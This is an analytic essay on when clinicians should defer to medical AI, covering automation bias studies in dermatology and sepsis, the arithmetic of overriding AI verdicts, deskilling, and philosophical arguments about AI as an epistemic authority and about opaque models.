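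The label had no significant effect on the physicians' accuracy. Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, yet they followed it just as often. Both the radiologists and the emergency and internal medicine physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues call these physicians "susceptible", which may be unfair to a few who might have been wrong anyway. The cases included some that doctors often misread, and no group read the X-rays without advice for comparison.

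Other researchers emphasise the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, in which people override a system even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues finding that people discount correct AI advice. The same doctor can have both faults. A radiologist who gives every AI suggestion half the weight it deserves will still sometimes follow a bad one and sometimes reject a good one. Telling doctors to trust AI more or less would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, so they need to know which cases the AI is likely to get wrong.

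### Explanations for doctors and for the public

One way to help doctors spot the AI's errors is to have the software explain its answers. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma or an ordinary mole. In the second, 153 primary care doctors named the disease in images of various skin conditions. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and some also saw an explanation: a heat map of the important parts of the image, a set of similar images, or a few sentences from a language model.

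Among the public, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Written explanations produced the largest gain when the AI was right (13.4 points) and the largest loss when it was wrong (21.1 points). The net effect was positive because the researchers had chosen images so that the AI was right on ten out of every 12:

$$\frac{10 \times 13.4 - 2 \times 21.1}{12} \approx 7.7 \text{ points}$$

If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the gain would disappear once its accuracy fell to about 61%. The explanations misled people even though the features they described were real. In one case, the AI had called an irregular but harmless mole a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, but a dermatologist would know that some harmless moles are asymmetrical too.

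The doctors seemed far more resistant. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues describe expertise as a "cognitive firewall". But without help, these doctors had named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so they had very little accuracy to lose by following a wrong prediction. The researchers also tested 320 medical students on the same images and found that they deferred more than the doctors, which is better evidence that expertise protects against wrong predictions. However, their measure of deference counts anyone who misdiagnosed every image that the AI misdiagnosed, including people who didn't know the answer.

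More strikingly, the doctors made little use of the system. Their accuracy rose by 21.5 points, to about 33%, while the AI was right on roughly 79% of the images. Copying it would have more than doubled their score. This shows that doctors can resist wrong advice and still fail to use much of the right advice. It doesn't show that they should copy software in the clinic, because the researchers fixed the AI's accuracy by choosing the images, and the doctors knew nothing else about the patients.

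Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best on average when they saw only the AI's prediction, but the difference between this and written explanations was not statistically significant. Written explanations did bring clinicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help them decide when to ask a colleague.

Xu and colleagues also varied whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's prediction. Seeing it first made no difference to final accuracy, but it increased the share of people who deferred to the AI completely. Among doctors who got written explanations, that share rose by 19 percentage points, which amounts to only three or four people because each combination of explanation and order had about 19 doctors. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first is still sensible, because it takes little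 effort and records what they thought on their own.

### AI alone against AI with a doctor

If AI-aided doctors often do no better than the AI alone, a hospital might ask whether it needs the doctor. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026, argues that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. It also argues that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, adding a doctor to catch its errors makes the results worse. It therefore expects AI alone to provide the best care in these tasks. The essay disagrees with the physician Robert Wachter, who expects AI-aided doctors to be the highest tier of medicine and AI-only care to be its "economy class".

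Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) names the authors and their interests. Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist, and Abe Baker-Butler is the second author. Neal Khosla is the chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health, OpenAI and other AI ventures. Two of the four therefore stand to gain if hospitals and regulators accept the argument. The argument may still be right, but the essay is a forecast based on selected studies, and readers have to rely on the authors' judgement about which studies matter.

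*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* relies mainly on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It reports the results as standardised differences, in which 0.5 means half a standard deviation. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

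The essay also relies on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies which, as quoted in Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. The essay's argument requires a stronger finding, that supervision makes care worse. If a team only equals the AI, as in the PanDerm experiment, supervision may be a poor use of a doctor's time, but it doesn't make care worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reached a similar result for language models. In studies that tested people alone, AI alone and people with AI, people with AI did not always outperform AI alone, though the researchers call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

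The argument also depends on AI being consistently better than clinicians. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases and that some recent studies found doctors equal or superior. The most experienced dermatologists slightly outperformed PanDerm in its largest test, and AMIE did not significantly outperform clinicians in its clinic study. The essay may be right about some narrow tasks, but it hasn't shown that clinicians' supervision of AI now makes results worse in live medicine as a whole.

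Other research suggests that doctors can still improve on good software, because the two make different mistakes. One study combined more than 40,000 diagnoses that doctors and five language models made for over 2,100 written cases. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* reports that groups with both doctors and models were more accurate than either doctors or models alone. In a smaller study by Lam and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, described in *Human-AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, input from physicians improved language models' diagnoses of complex cases.

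These results are compatible with the meta-analysis, because a group can benefit from a doctor's independent answer even if that doctor would do harm by overruling the AI. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of physicians giving advice on clinical cases, suggests that much of the possible benefit is lost. Physicians who could consult a language model did only modestly better than those who couldn't, and worse than the best models alone. They exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the model on average and left many of its good recommendations out of their answers. Plans that combined their own recommendations with all of the model's would have scored higher than either their actual answers or the model's. Real plans can't include every recommendation, since each test or drug has drawbacks, but the doctors evidently knew things that were missing from the model's answers.

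### The arithmetic of overriding

A competent doctor can make a good system less accurate by reviewing its answers. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor reviews them all. She corrects four of its ten mistakes but also overturns nine of its 90 right answers. That leaves 81 + 4 = 85 correct cases, five fewer than if nobody had reviewed the AI's answers.

For the general case, let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $c$ the share of its wrong answers that the doctor corrects, and $w$ the share of its right answers that she wrongly overturns. Then

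$$\text{final accuracy} = a(1-w) + (1-a)c$$

Review improves accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the wrongly overturned answers, so that $(1-a)c > aw$. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{c}{w} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

At 90% accuracy, the right-hand side is 9. The doctor must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, because the AI gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. The table shows how quickly this requirement grows with the AI's accuracy if she continues to correct 40% of its mistakes.

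| AI's accuracy | How many times likelier she must be to overturn a wrong answer than a right one | Largest share of right answers she can overturn without lowering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

The condition doesn't depend on the doctor's own accuracy. A doctor who would get only 70 of the 100 cases right on her own can still improve on the AI's results if she intervenes only when she has information the AI lacks, such as that the "lesion" is a tattoo. A doctor who is as accurate as the AI can make the results worse by overturning its answers whenever she has a mild doubt. If every case has two possible answers, she improves the results only if more than half of her changes are right. In the example, only four of her 13 changes were right.

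Clinicians at the TREWS hospitals passed this test when they dismissed alerts, since roughly seven in eight of their dismissals were right. Most TREWS alerts were false, so clinicians had far more chances to correct an error than to override a correct alert. The meta-analysis's finding that human review hurts when AI is better therefore can't justify removing doctors from the review of sepsis alerts that are usually wrong.

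Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equal, which doctors and patients don't. Suppose the four AI mistakes that the doctor corrected were missed melanomas, and the nine correct answers she overrode were harmless moles that she sent for biopsy. Accuracy still falls from 90% to 85%, but most people would accept nine unnecessary biopsies to catch four melanomas. If she had dismissed nine melanomas that the AI had found and spared four people a biopsy, accuracy would be the same, but her review would have done serious harm. A hospital needs to know how many overrides change a diagnosis from benign to malignant and how many do the reverse.

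Researchers can measure $c$ and $w$ by recording the doctor's first diagnosis, the AI's answer and the final decision for each case. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) tests its formal conditions for a benefit on seven clinical datasets in which clinicians answered first and then saw the AI's advice. The datasets include 21 medical professionals reading heart traces and 274 assessing endoscopy images. But the AI in those studies was simulated, so the researchers decided what kinds of mistakes it made. Doctors may be better or worse at catching real software's mistakes, and a hospital would have to measure this with its own system and staff.

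### Losing the skill to disagree

Doctors can only correct the AI's mistakes if they can still do the task themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors then used the AI in some procedures and not in others. In procedures without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

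The drop is large, and these were experienced doctors. If it reflects lost skill, patients examined without AI were worse off because their doctors had been using it on other patients. But the study was observational and compared different patients at different times. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled in the second period, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. Perhaps the doctors had come to rely on the software and searched less carefully when it was off. That would harm patients just as much, but it might be easier to reverse. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more, then test both groups without it.

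Clinicians can also learn from AI. Tschandl and colleagues noticed from heat maps that their network relied heavily on the surrounding skin to identify actinic keratosis, a lesion caused by sun damage. Doctors tend to concentrate on the lesion itself. The researchers taught medical students to look for sun damage in the surrounding skin, and the students' accuracy on these lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. This doesn't contradict the Polish result, because the students learned a rule and applied it themselves, whereas the endoscopists had software doing part of the search for them.

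The *JAMA* essay cites deskilling as one reason why the gap between AI and doctors will probably widen. That prediction may be correct, but it is an odd argument for AI-only care, because deskilling widens the gap by making doctors less accurate. Suppose the person in Jäger's example, who is right 78% of the time, relied for several years on the source that is right 80% of the time, and her own accuracy fell to 65%. The source would then have a substantial lead and could become an authority for her, even though it was no more reliable than before.

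The override condition would also become harder to meet. A dermatologist who has lost practice would correct fewer of the AI's mistakes, so $c$ would fall, and unless she also overturned fewer right answers, her review would start to reduce accuracy. A trial at that stage could correctly find that AI alone outperforms AI with a doctor, even if the opposite was true when the hospital bought the software. If the AI's lead over doctors grows, the software may have improved or the doctors may have got worse. To tell which, hospitals would need to test their clinicians without AI before introducing it and at intervals afterwards, on cases of similar difficulty.

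## The argument from higher accuracy to a duty to defer

Suppose a hospital tested its clinicians and its software and found that the software really was more accurate. Would each doctor then have a duty to believe its diagnoses over her own? Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* (2021), argue that she would. In numbered steps, their argument is:

1. In some area of medicine, an AI system is more accurate, more reliable and more knowledgeable than the practitioner.
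2. The practitioner knows this.
3. Anyone who knows of a source that is superior in these ways should treat it as an expert and align her verdicts with it, everything else being equal.
4. So the practitioner should align her verdicts in that area with the system's, everything else being equal.

An analogy supports step 3. A GP who is unsure how to read an MR scan should adopt the opinion of a specialist in reading them, because the specialist knows more and makes fewer mistakes. If a system outperforms the specialist in every respect in which she outperforms the GP, it takes over her role. "Everything else being equal" allows for exceptions, such as practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, or a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis. Bjerring and Busch's larger point is that this duty conflicts with patient-centred care, so they aren't urging doctors to obey software.

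Bjerring and Busch also don't claim that step 1 is true yet. They assume it, and set aside problems such as unreproducible results as "childhood diseases". They expect it to become true partly because one classifier correctly distinguished recurrent brain tumours from radiation damage in 12 of 15 cases, while two neuroradiologists got seven and eight right. They also cite a retinal system with an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. Fifteen cases is a very small sample, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the retinal system's lead shrank considerably when clinicians could see the patient's history and notes.

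Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, accepts the same duty and adds a practical reason for it. Medical AI is supposed to reduce human error, and it can't do this unless clinicians usually give a very reliable system more weight than their own judgement. That seems right, but clinicians who do this are still weighing the system against their own judgement, and step 3 requires more than that.

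### A classifier that is just as confident

Grote and Berens (2020) imagine a dermatologist who is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease, while an algorithm reports a different one with similar confidence. Should she wake her superior for another opinion, or would he be right to complain that the algorithm had already given one?

They doubt that she can settle the matter by comparing the two confidence levels. Neural networks often report more confidence than their accuracy warrants, and people's confidence doesn't track their accuracy well either. If both were well calibrated, so that each was right 80% of the time when 80% confident, she would know how to weigh them. She also can't ask the algorithm for its reasons, though she could ask a colleague.

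Philosophers have two standard views on disagreement between equally competent people. Under the Equal Weight View, you should become less confident when you learn that such a person disagrees with you, while under the Steadfast View you may keep your opinion. Grote and Berens take the Equal Weight View to favour deferring to the algorithm, but it seems to imply giving both diagnoses equal weight, which would leave the dermatologist undecided between the two diseases.

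Grote and Berens allow that deferring might be reasonable, especially for a novice, because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But they hold that a doctor can't currently assess how well placed the algorithm is, so a decision to defer lacks proper support. Later writers have tended to leave out this second point. Hatherley cites Grote and Berens for an obligation to defer, and Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, count them among the defenders of a "deference approach", though Grote and Berens are better described as undecided.

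### Following the better record

The track-record argument supports step 3 better than the analogy does. If a source is right more often than you are, you will form the most true beliefs by adopting its verdict every time. Whenever your own reasons lead you to overrule it, you are more likely to be rejecting a right answer than a wrong one.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, dermatologists and a classifier each judged 94 dermoscopic images for melanoma. On average, both were right on 52 images and both were wrong on seven. The classifier alone was right on 25, and the dermatologist alone on ten. One can use these counts to calculate how a dermatologist would score under different policies.

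| What she does when they disagree | Images right, out of 94 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 62 |
| Tosses a coin | 69 or 70 |
| Always takes the classifier's answer | 77 |
| Always picks whichever is right | 87 |

Deferring only some of the time is less accurate than always deferring if the dermatologist chooses when to disagree no better than chance. In the study, dermatologists switched to the classifier's answer on only 46% of the images where it alone was right, so they missed more than half of the available gain. But the last row shows ten images that were better left to the dermatologist, which the track-record argument leaves out. If she can recognise enough of them without wrongly overriding the classifier on too many of the other 25, she will be more accurate than if she always defers. The argument therefore works only for someone who can't tell in which disagreements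 the classifier is right.

Applying preemption to software also raises the question of whether software can be an authority. Rico Hauswald, in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), argues that some AI systems can. He favours a functionalist view, on which, as Lange describes it, an authority only has to be better placed to supply reliable knowledge, whether or not it has beliefs. Lange adds that AI systems already give advice in roles that experts used to fill, and that laypeople often can't follow a human expert's reasoning either.

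Others resist the label. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that real expertise takes understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. At most, they say, a person and a system working well together count as an expert. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, objects that Hauswald and others revise existing concepts to suit AI, or invent new ones, without making much progress on the important questions.

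For the duty to defer, I think the label can be left open, since neither meaning of it helps the argument.

If "authority" means only a better-placed source, calling the software an authority repeats step 1. Pozzi and colleagues use Arnon Keren's definition, in which an authority is a source whose verdict replaces your other reasons. Calling the software an authority in that sense already assumes step 3.

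### Objections to replacing your own reasons

Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection, as *Preemptive Authority* explains it, is that someone who sets her own reasons aside in favour of an expert's verdict can't notice when that verdict is outrageous. If she weighed the verdict against her own reasons, she could sometimes see that it was obviously false and doubt the expert instead. For example, if a classifier gives a 99% probability of melanoma for a spot of ink that wipes off, the doctor should be able to count that against the result. Lackey also worries about people whose community has taught them to trust a bad authority, because preemption takes away the reasons that might have led them to stop trusting it.

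Christoph Jäger objects that preemption separates a belief from its basis. A dermatologist may believe that a mole is harmless because of its even colour and regular structure. If she comes to believe it only because the software cleared it, she loses some understanding and is less well equipped to judge the next mole. Katherine Dormandy objects that when a doctor and an authority reach the same diagnosis, the doctor seems better supported if she adds the authority's verdict to her own reasons than if she replaces them with it. Dormandy holds that this is so even if the authority has already taken the doctor's reasons into account.

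Lange argues that AI makes such problems worse in three ways:

- A system with an impressive record can seem infallible, so users assume that it has already considered whatever they noticed.
- Software doesn't hesitate or contradict itself in ways that would reveal a bad source, so people find it harder to stop trusting one.
- A human expert can usually offer some reasons in place of the ones you give up, while many AI systems return only an output.

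The first two points depend heavily on the system. Readers in Tschandl and colleagues' study followed a skin classifier into errors that the researchers had planted. But probably nobody who works with sepsis alerts thinks them infallible, and clinicians at the TREWS hospitals rejected most of those they evaluated. COMPOSER also has a failure marker, since it labels some patients "indeterminate". Lange's comparison leaves out an advantage that software has over human experts. Researchers can run the same version on thousands of stored cases and count its mistakes, which they can rarely do with a consultant.

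Wolkenstein (2024) uses the debate to ask whether people are right to mistrust black-box algorithms. On this account, they may fear that if an algorithm is an authority, they must let its diagnosis replace everything else they believe, even in a matter of life and death. Wolkenstein argues that preemptionism, the view that would require this, is false, so the fear doesn't justify the mistrust. But the case against preemptionism also supports keeping some safeguards, so Wolkenstein defends a limited mistrust that rises with the stakes. A patient with no prior opinion can accept a well-validated system's diagnosis. If another test conflicts with it, someone has to weigh the two, for instance by comparing their past records. The safeguard could be a second algorithm instead of a doctor.

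Wolkenstein admits to having no evidence that fear of preemption makes people wary. Even if it does, refuting preemptionism would remove only one reason for mistrust. A nurse who has seen a run of false sepsis alerts has good reason to doubt the next one, whichever theory of authority is right.

### Default deference with four exceptions

Lange's own proposal is that users should defer to an AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

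1. The question lies outside the area in which the system has a validated record.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

All four occur in skin cancer and sepsis. For example, a lesion on the sole of the foot is outside DERM's area. The Michigan results were evidence that Epic's first model was unreliable. A dermatologist who learns that a mole has doubled in size since spring has a reason that a classifier working from a single image lacks.

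The third exception, which suspends deference when a comparable source disagrees with the software, limits the duty to defer much more than it seems to. Expert dermatologists and classifiers perform comparably on dermoscopic images, so an expert who disagrees with the software is herself a comparable source and need not defer. If she agrees with it, she has nothing to defer about. The default therefore matters mainly to people who are clearly less accurate than the software, such as many GPs. This fits a suggestion from one of Bjerring and Busch's reviewers that junior clinicians may have a stronger duty to rely on AI than experienced ones.

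Lange presents the rule as a total evidence view, but it mixes that view with preemption. On a pure total evidence view, the doctor's impression of the mole always counts for something, however little. Under Lange's rule, if none of the exceptions applies, the user defers, and her ordinary impressions don't affect what she believes. Preemptionists could accept most of this, since Zagzebski also allows that you should stop treating a source as an authority when it goes badly wrong. One difference is that Lange's user has to keep considering her own reasons to notice the exceptions, which may also help her keep her skills. The fourth exception also lets her weigh new evidence directly. But the rule doesn't specify how confident she should be once she stops deferring, so she has to calculate that.

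### One disagreement, worked through

Suppose 20% of the lesions in a clinic are cancer. The AI has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 77%. The doctor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 74%, which puts her between the non-expert and expert dermatologists in Salinas and colleagues' review. The AI classifies a lesion as malignant, and the doctor, who hasn't seen the AI's output, judges the same lesion benign.

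Of 1,000 lesions, 200 are cancer. The AI flags 174 of these and 184 of the 800 benign lesions, so 174 of its 358 flags are correct, or about 49%. A clinician who defers completely to the AI should therefore believe that a flagged lesion has about a 49% chance of being cancer.

Now suppose that their errors are independent given the diagnosis. This means that, among cancers, the doctor is no likelier to miss one that the AI missed, and that the same goes for false alarms on benign lesions. She will then call 20% of the 174 flagged cancers benign, which is about 35, and 74% of the 184 false alarms, which is about 136. Of the 171 lesions on which they disagree in this way, 35 are cancer, or about 20%. In odds, the calculation is:

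$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times \frac{0.87}{0.23} \times \frac{0.20}{0.74} \approx 0.26$$

Odds of 0.26 to 1 are a probability of about 20%, which was the clinic's starting probability. The two verdicts cancel out, even though one source is better than the other.

The result changes if the AI already has all the doctor's information. Suppose she calls malignant 91% of the lesions the AI flags and about 7% of those it clears, whether or not they are cancer. Her sensitivity and specificity are still 80% and 74%, but her verdict is now just the AI's with random errors added. She would call about 32 of the 358 flagged lesions benign, and about 16 of those would be cancer. The probability of cancer in a flagged lesion therefore stays at 49% when she calls it benign, and she should defer.

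The table gives the probability of cancer for every combination of verdicts. The last column averages the clinician's and the algorithm's separate probabilities, following the "peer model" suggested in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*.

| AI's verdict | Doctor's verdict | Errors independent | Doctor adds nothing | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Malignant | 74% | 49% | 46% |
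| Malignant | Benign | 20% | 49% | 27% |
| Benign | Malignant | 11% | 4% | 24% |
| Benign | Benign | 1% | 4% | 5% |

Averaging is simple, but under it two verdicts can't reinforce each other. When both verdicts are "malignant", the averaged probability of malignancy is lower than the probability based on the AI's verdict alone.

The middle columns also bear on the dispute about agreement. If the doctor is only a noisy copy of the AI, her verdict of "malignant" would justify about 43% confidence that the lesion is malignant, and learning that the AI agrees raises this to 49%. So Jäger is right that she gains by adding an authority's verdict to her reasons, even when that verdict rests partly on the same reasons. But the AI's verdict alone would also have justified 49%, so preemption makes her no less accurate in this case. Dormandy's claim that the doctor's own reasons would still add support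 fails here, although it could hold if checking the same evidence twice catches some mistakes.

Whether the doctor should defer therefore depends on how much she knows that the AI doesn't, which their separate accuracy figures don't measure. A hospital could find out by recording her diagnosis before she sees the AI's, then comparing the flagged lesions she judged benign with those she judged malignant. In the worked example, she would judge nearly half of the flagged lesions benign if her errors were independent of the AI's, but only 9% if her diagnoses copied the AI's with random errors added.

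Some evidence suggests that people and software make fairly independent errors in dermatology. In the study of 94 melanoma images, the classifier was wrong about 18% of the images and the average dermatologist about 34%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong about roughly six images, and the actual number was about seven. This is only a rough test because the totals combine melanomas and moles. *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, a prospective study of nail disorders, found that experts tended to get the same cases right as each other, as did AI systems. Dermatologists and AI systems showed no agreement beyond chance, although the confidence intervals were wide. A second opinion from software may therefore be less redundant than one from a colleague with similar training.

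The TREWS figures allow the same calculation with real sepsis patients. Patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed were about four times as likely to have sepsis as those whose alerts they dismissed. If the clinicians' judgment had added no information, sepsis would have been about equally common in both groups. By contrast, Kamran and colleagues found that the score from Epic's first model already partly reflected the doctor's suspicion.

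Overlap in errors also matters when a clinician and an AI system agree. Pozzi and colleagues warn of "false confirmation", in which both are wrong and their agreement reinforces the clinician's mistake. On the seven melanoma images that dermatologists and the classifier both got wrong, the dermatologists kept their answer 99% of the time after seeing the classifier's.

A doctor can also act on an AI's flag without accepting its diagnosis. The doctor in the example would probably have good reason to order a biopsy even though she thinks the lesion is benign, because a 20% chance of cancer is more than three times the rate among urgent skin referrals in England.

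### Do the premises hold?

Step 1 requires a system to be superior in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, and no system for skin cancer or sepsis is clearly superior in all three. Skin classifiers are substantially more accurate than generalists on stored dermoscopic images, but PanDerm was slightly less accurate than the most experienced dermatologists in its largest test. For sepsis, hardly anyone has measured clinicians' accuracy. On reliability, the skin cancer networks lost much of their lead on images from new sources, and Do and colleagues' sepsis model did far worse in Berlin than in Boston. The case for superior knowledge is the weakest. Bjerring and Busch assume that future systems will have more information than even expert practitioners, but most skin classifiers get one picture and no patient history, such as how long the mole has been there.

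Hatherley notes that a 2019 review comparing deep learning with clinicians found 31,587 articles in its search, of which only 14 tested both on the same data. Fourteen studies were little evidence for a general duty to defer, although the low proportion is less of a problem than it seems, because most hits in a search like that are irrelevant. The many studies published since have strengthened the case for some tasks and some comparison groups, but have not established it for medicine as a whole.

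Step 2 is harder to satisfy than it appears, because the doctor has to know that the system is better than she is on patients like hers. A hospital that trusted Epic's information sheet would have expected far better results from the first sepsis model than Michigan measured. A doctor there could sincerely believe that the system was better than she was and be wrong.

Step 3 moves from a system's average accuracy to what a doctor should believe about one patient. Suppose that 95 of every 100 lesions are common types, on which an AI is right 90% of the time and a doctor 85%. On the other five, which are rare, the AI is right 20% of the time and the doctor 60%. On average, the AI is right about 86.5% of the time and the doctor about 83.8%. If the doctor cannot tell which kind of lesion she is looking at, the average is the best guide she has, and she should follow the AI. If she recognises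 the lesion as a rare type, the average no longer applies. Something like this happened in the challenge reported by Combalia and colleagues, where algorithms beat experts on melanoma but did far worse than the experts on conditions missing from the training data.

A defender of step 3 could reply that the duty holds only "in a given medical domain", and that rare lesions are a different domain. This preserves the principle but makes step 1 harder to establish, because each narrower domain needs its own evidence. For example, the study of DERM in routine use included only two cancers on the darkest skin.

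Pozzi and colleagues object that the argument overlooks how much of medicine isn't a matter of accuracy. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor, who has heard the patient's worries about bleeding, prefers to monitor her. The two draw on different evidence and may weigh the risks differently, so the doctor might reasonably settle on a short course of treatment. The case is a good reason not to extend the duty to defer from diagnosis to treatment. But it doesn't refute Bjerring and Busch, because the duty they defend applies only to a system that outperforms clinicians, and the imagined system performs only about as well as they do.

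### Can a system exceed the experts who labelled its data?

If software learns from experts' labels, it may seem that it can't know more than they do. But it can outperform each of them. Suppose three dermatologists label every image, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority label is right whenever at least two of them are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

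A majority of nine dermatologists would be right about 98% of the time. A network trained on many similar images can benefit in much the same way, even if each image has only one label. But more labels don't help with a mistake the dermatologists share, such as taking the same kind of early melanoma for a harmless mole. Grote and Berens's reason for deferring is that the algorithm has learned from several experts. It is therefore a good reason for a novice to defer, but a much weaker one for those experts on cases they all find hard.

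Better labels can remove this limit. A biopsy gives the network information that no dermatologist could get by looking at the skin. The reference standard for IDx-DR came from more detailed images than the software received. The label can also come from a later event, such as septic shock the next day. In these cases the software can be right where a doctor with the same inputs would usually be wrong.

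When expert consensus is the reference standard, as it was for some lesions in many of the skin studies, every disagreement with it counts as an error, so no system can score higher than the group that set it. The problem is more fundamental for sepsis, because the Sepsis-3 label depends on whether clinicians suspected infection. If a system found sepsis in patients whom every clinician had overlooked, those detections would count as false alarms, even though they would be the strongest case for deferring to it.

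## Whether a system that gives no reasons can be an authority

A doctor alerted to possible sepsis in a patient nobody suspected of infection would want to know why. A colleague could point to the patient's cold hands or quickening breath, but many sepsis models and skin classifiers give only a score or a label. Philosophers who accept that such systems can be very accurate disagree about whether the missing reasons matter, and about whether something that has no reasons could be an authority at all.

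### Kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when its users cannot follow how it reached its output. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, illustrate this by imagining that someone halts a running algorithm at an arbitrary moment. Nobody could describe the state of all its variables, reconstruct how they reached that state or predict how they would change next, because there are too many variables and people calculate too slowly and make too many mistakes.

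Durán and Jongsma separate this kind of opacity from two others, which they take from a paper by Burrell. A company may keep its algorithm secret, or users may lack the technical training to read it. Epic's first sepsis model was opaque mostly because of secrecy. It was a logistic regression, so anyone who had its weights could work out a patient's score with a calculator. A neural network with millions of weights stays opaque even if its makers publish them all, and the philosophical debate is mainly about such systems.

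Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) points out that human minds are also often opaque to each other, and sometimes to themselves. A dermatologist who recognises a melanoma at a glance may struggle to say what she saw. The essay treats opacity as largely a practical matter of weighing the benefit of an output against the effort of understanding how it was produced.

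### Lithium and the demand for reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can fully explain, because nobody understands the body as well as structural engineers understand bridges. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors are justified in prescribing these drugs because there is evidence that they work. London thinks the same kind of evidence can justify using an opaque program, if researchers have tested it on the task doctors will use it for.

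He adds that a good explanation can be worse than none. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. The theory was plausible, but a series of trials eventually showed it was false.

Critics of opaque systems often cite a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, which was true only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct how asthma affected the score. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under existing care. Its predictions would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used them to decide who needed care, which nobody had tested. This explanation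 of the mistake is fair, but somebody has to notice such a mistake before patients are harmed, and seeing "asthma lowers risk" in a model is a good way to do that.

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that the comparison between opaque programs and lithium fails. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it acts on the brain, but she knows why she is giving it to this patient. His mood is unstable, the trials included people of his age and sex, and she can look up how many of them improved. An opaque program might give her the probability that a treatment will work, but she couldn't find out which facts about the patient had strongly affected it.

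Chan sees this as a problem of care as well as evidence. A patient who gets a frightening diagnosis may deny it if nobody can explain it, and Chan cites research in which patients were more likely to keep to their treatment if all their questions had been answered. Chan would therefore allow doctors to use opaque AI in only two situations. The first is "co-pilot" use, where the doctor can independently confirm a suggestion once she has seen it, as a writer can with a spellchecker. The second is when a patient's situation is dire, under conditions similar to those for experimental drugs.

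Lithium and AI are more alike than Chan allows. A dermatologist can also know why she relies on a classifier for a particular patient. She may know that it caught nearly all the cancers in studies of lesions like his, on similar skin, photographed through the same lens. The psychiatrist has the same sort of reason for prescribing lithium, since no one knows which of a patient's characteristics make it work. But the dermatologist can't tell whether the label came from the mole or from a pen mark beside it, and she won't find out soon, because a patient wrongly cleared of skin cancer feels fine until the cancer grows. By contrast, the psychiatrist can see over the following weeks whether her patient improves, and stop the drug if he doesn't.

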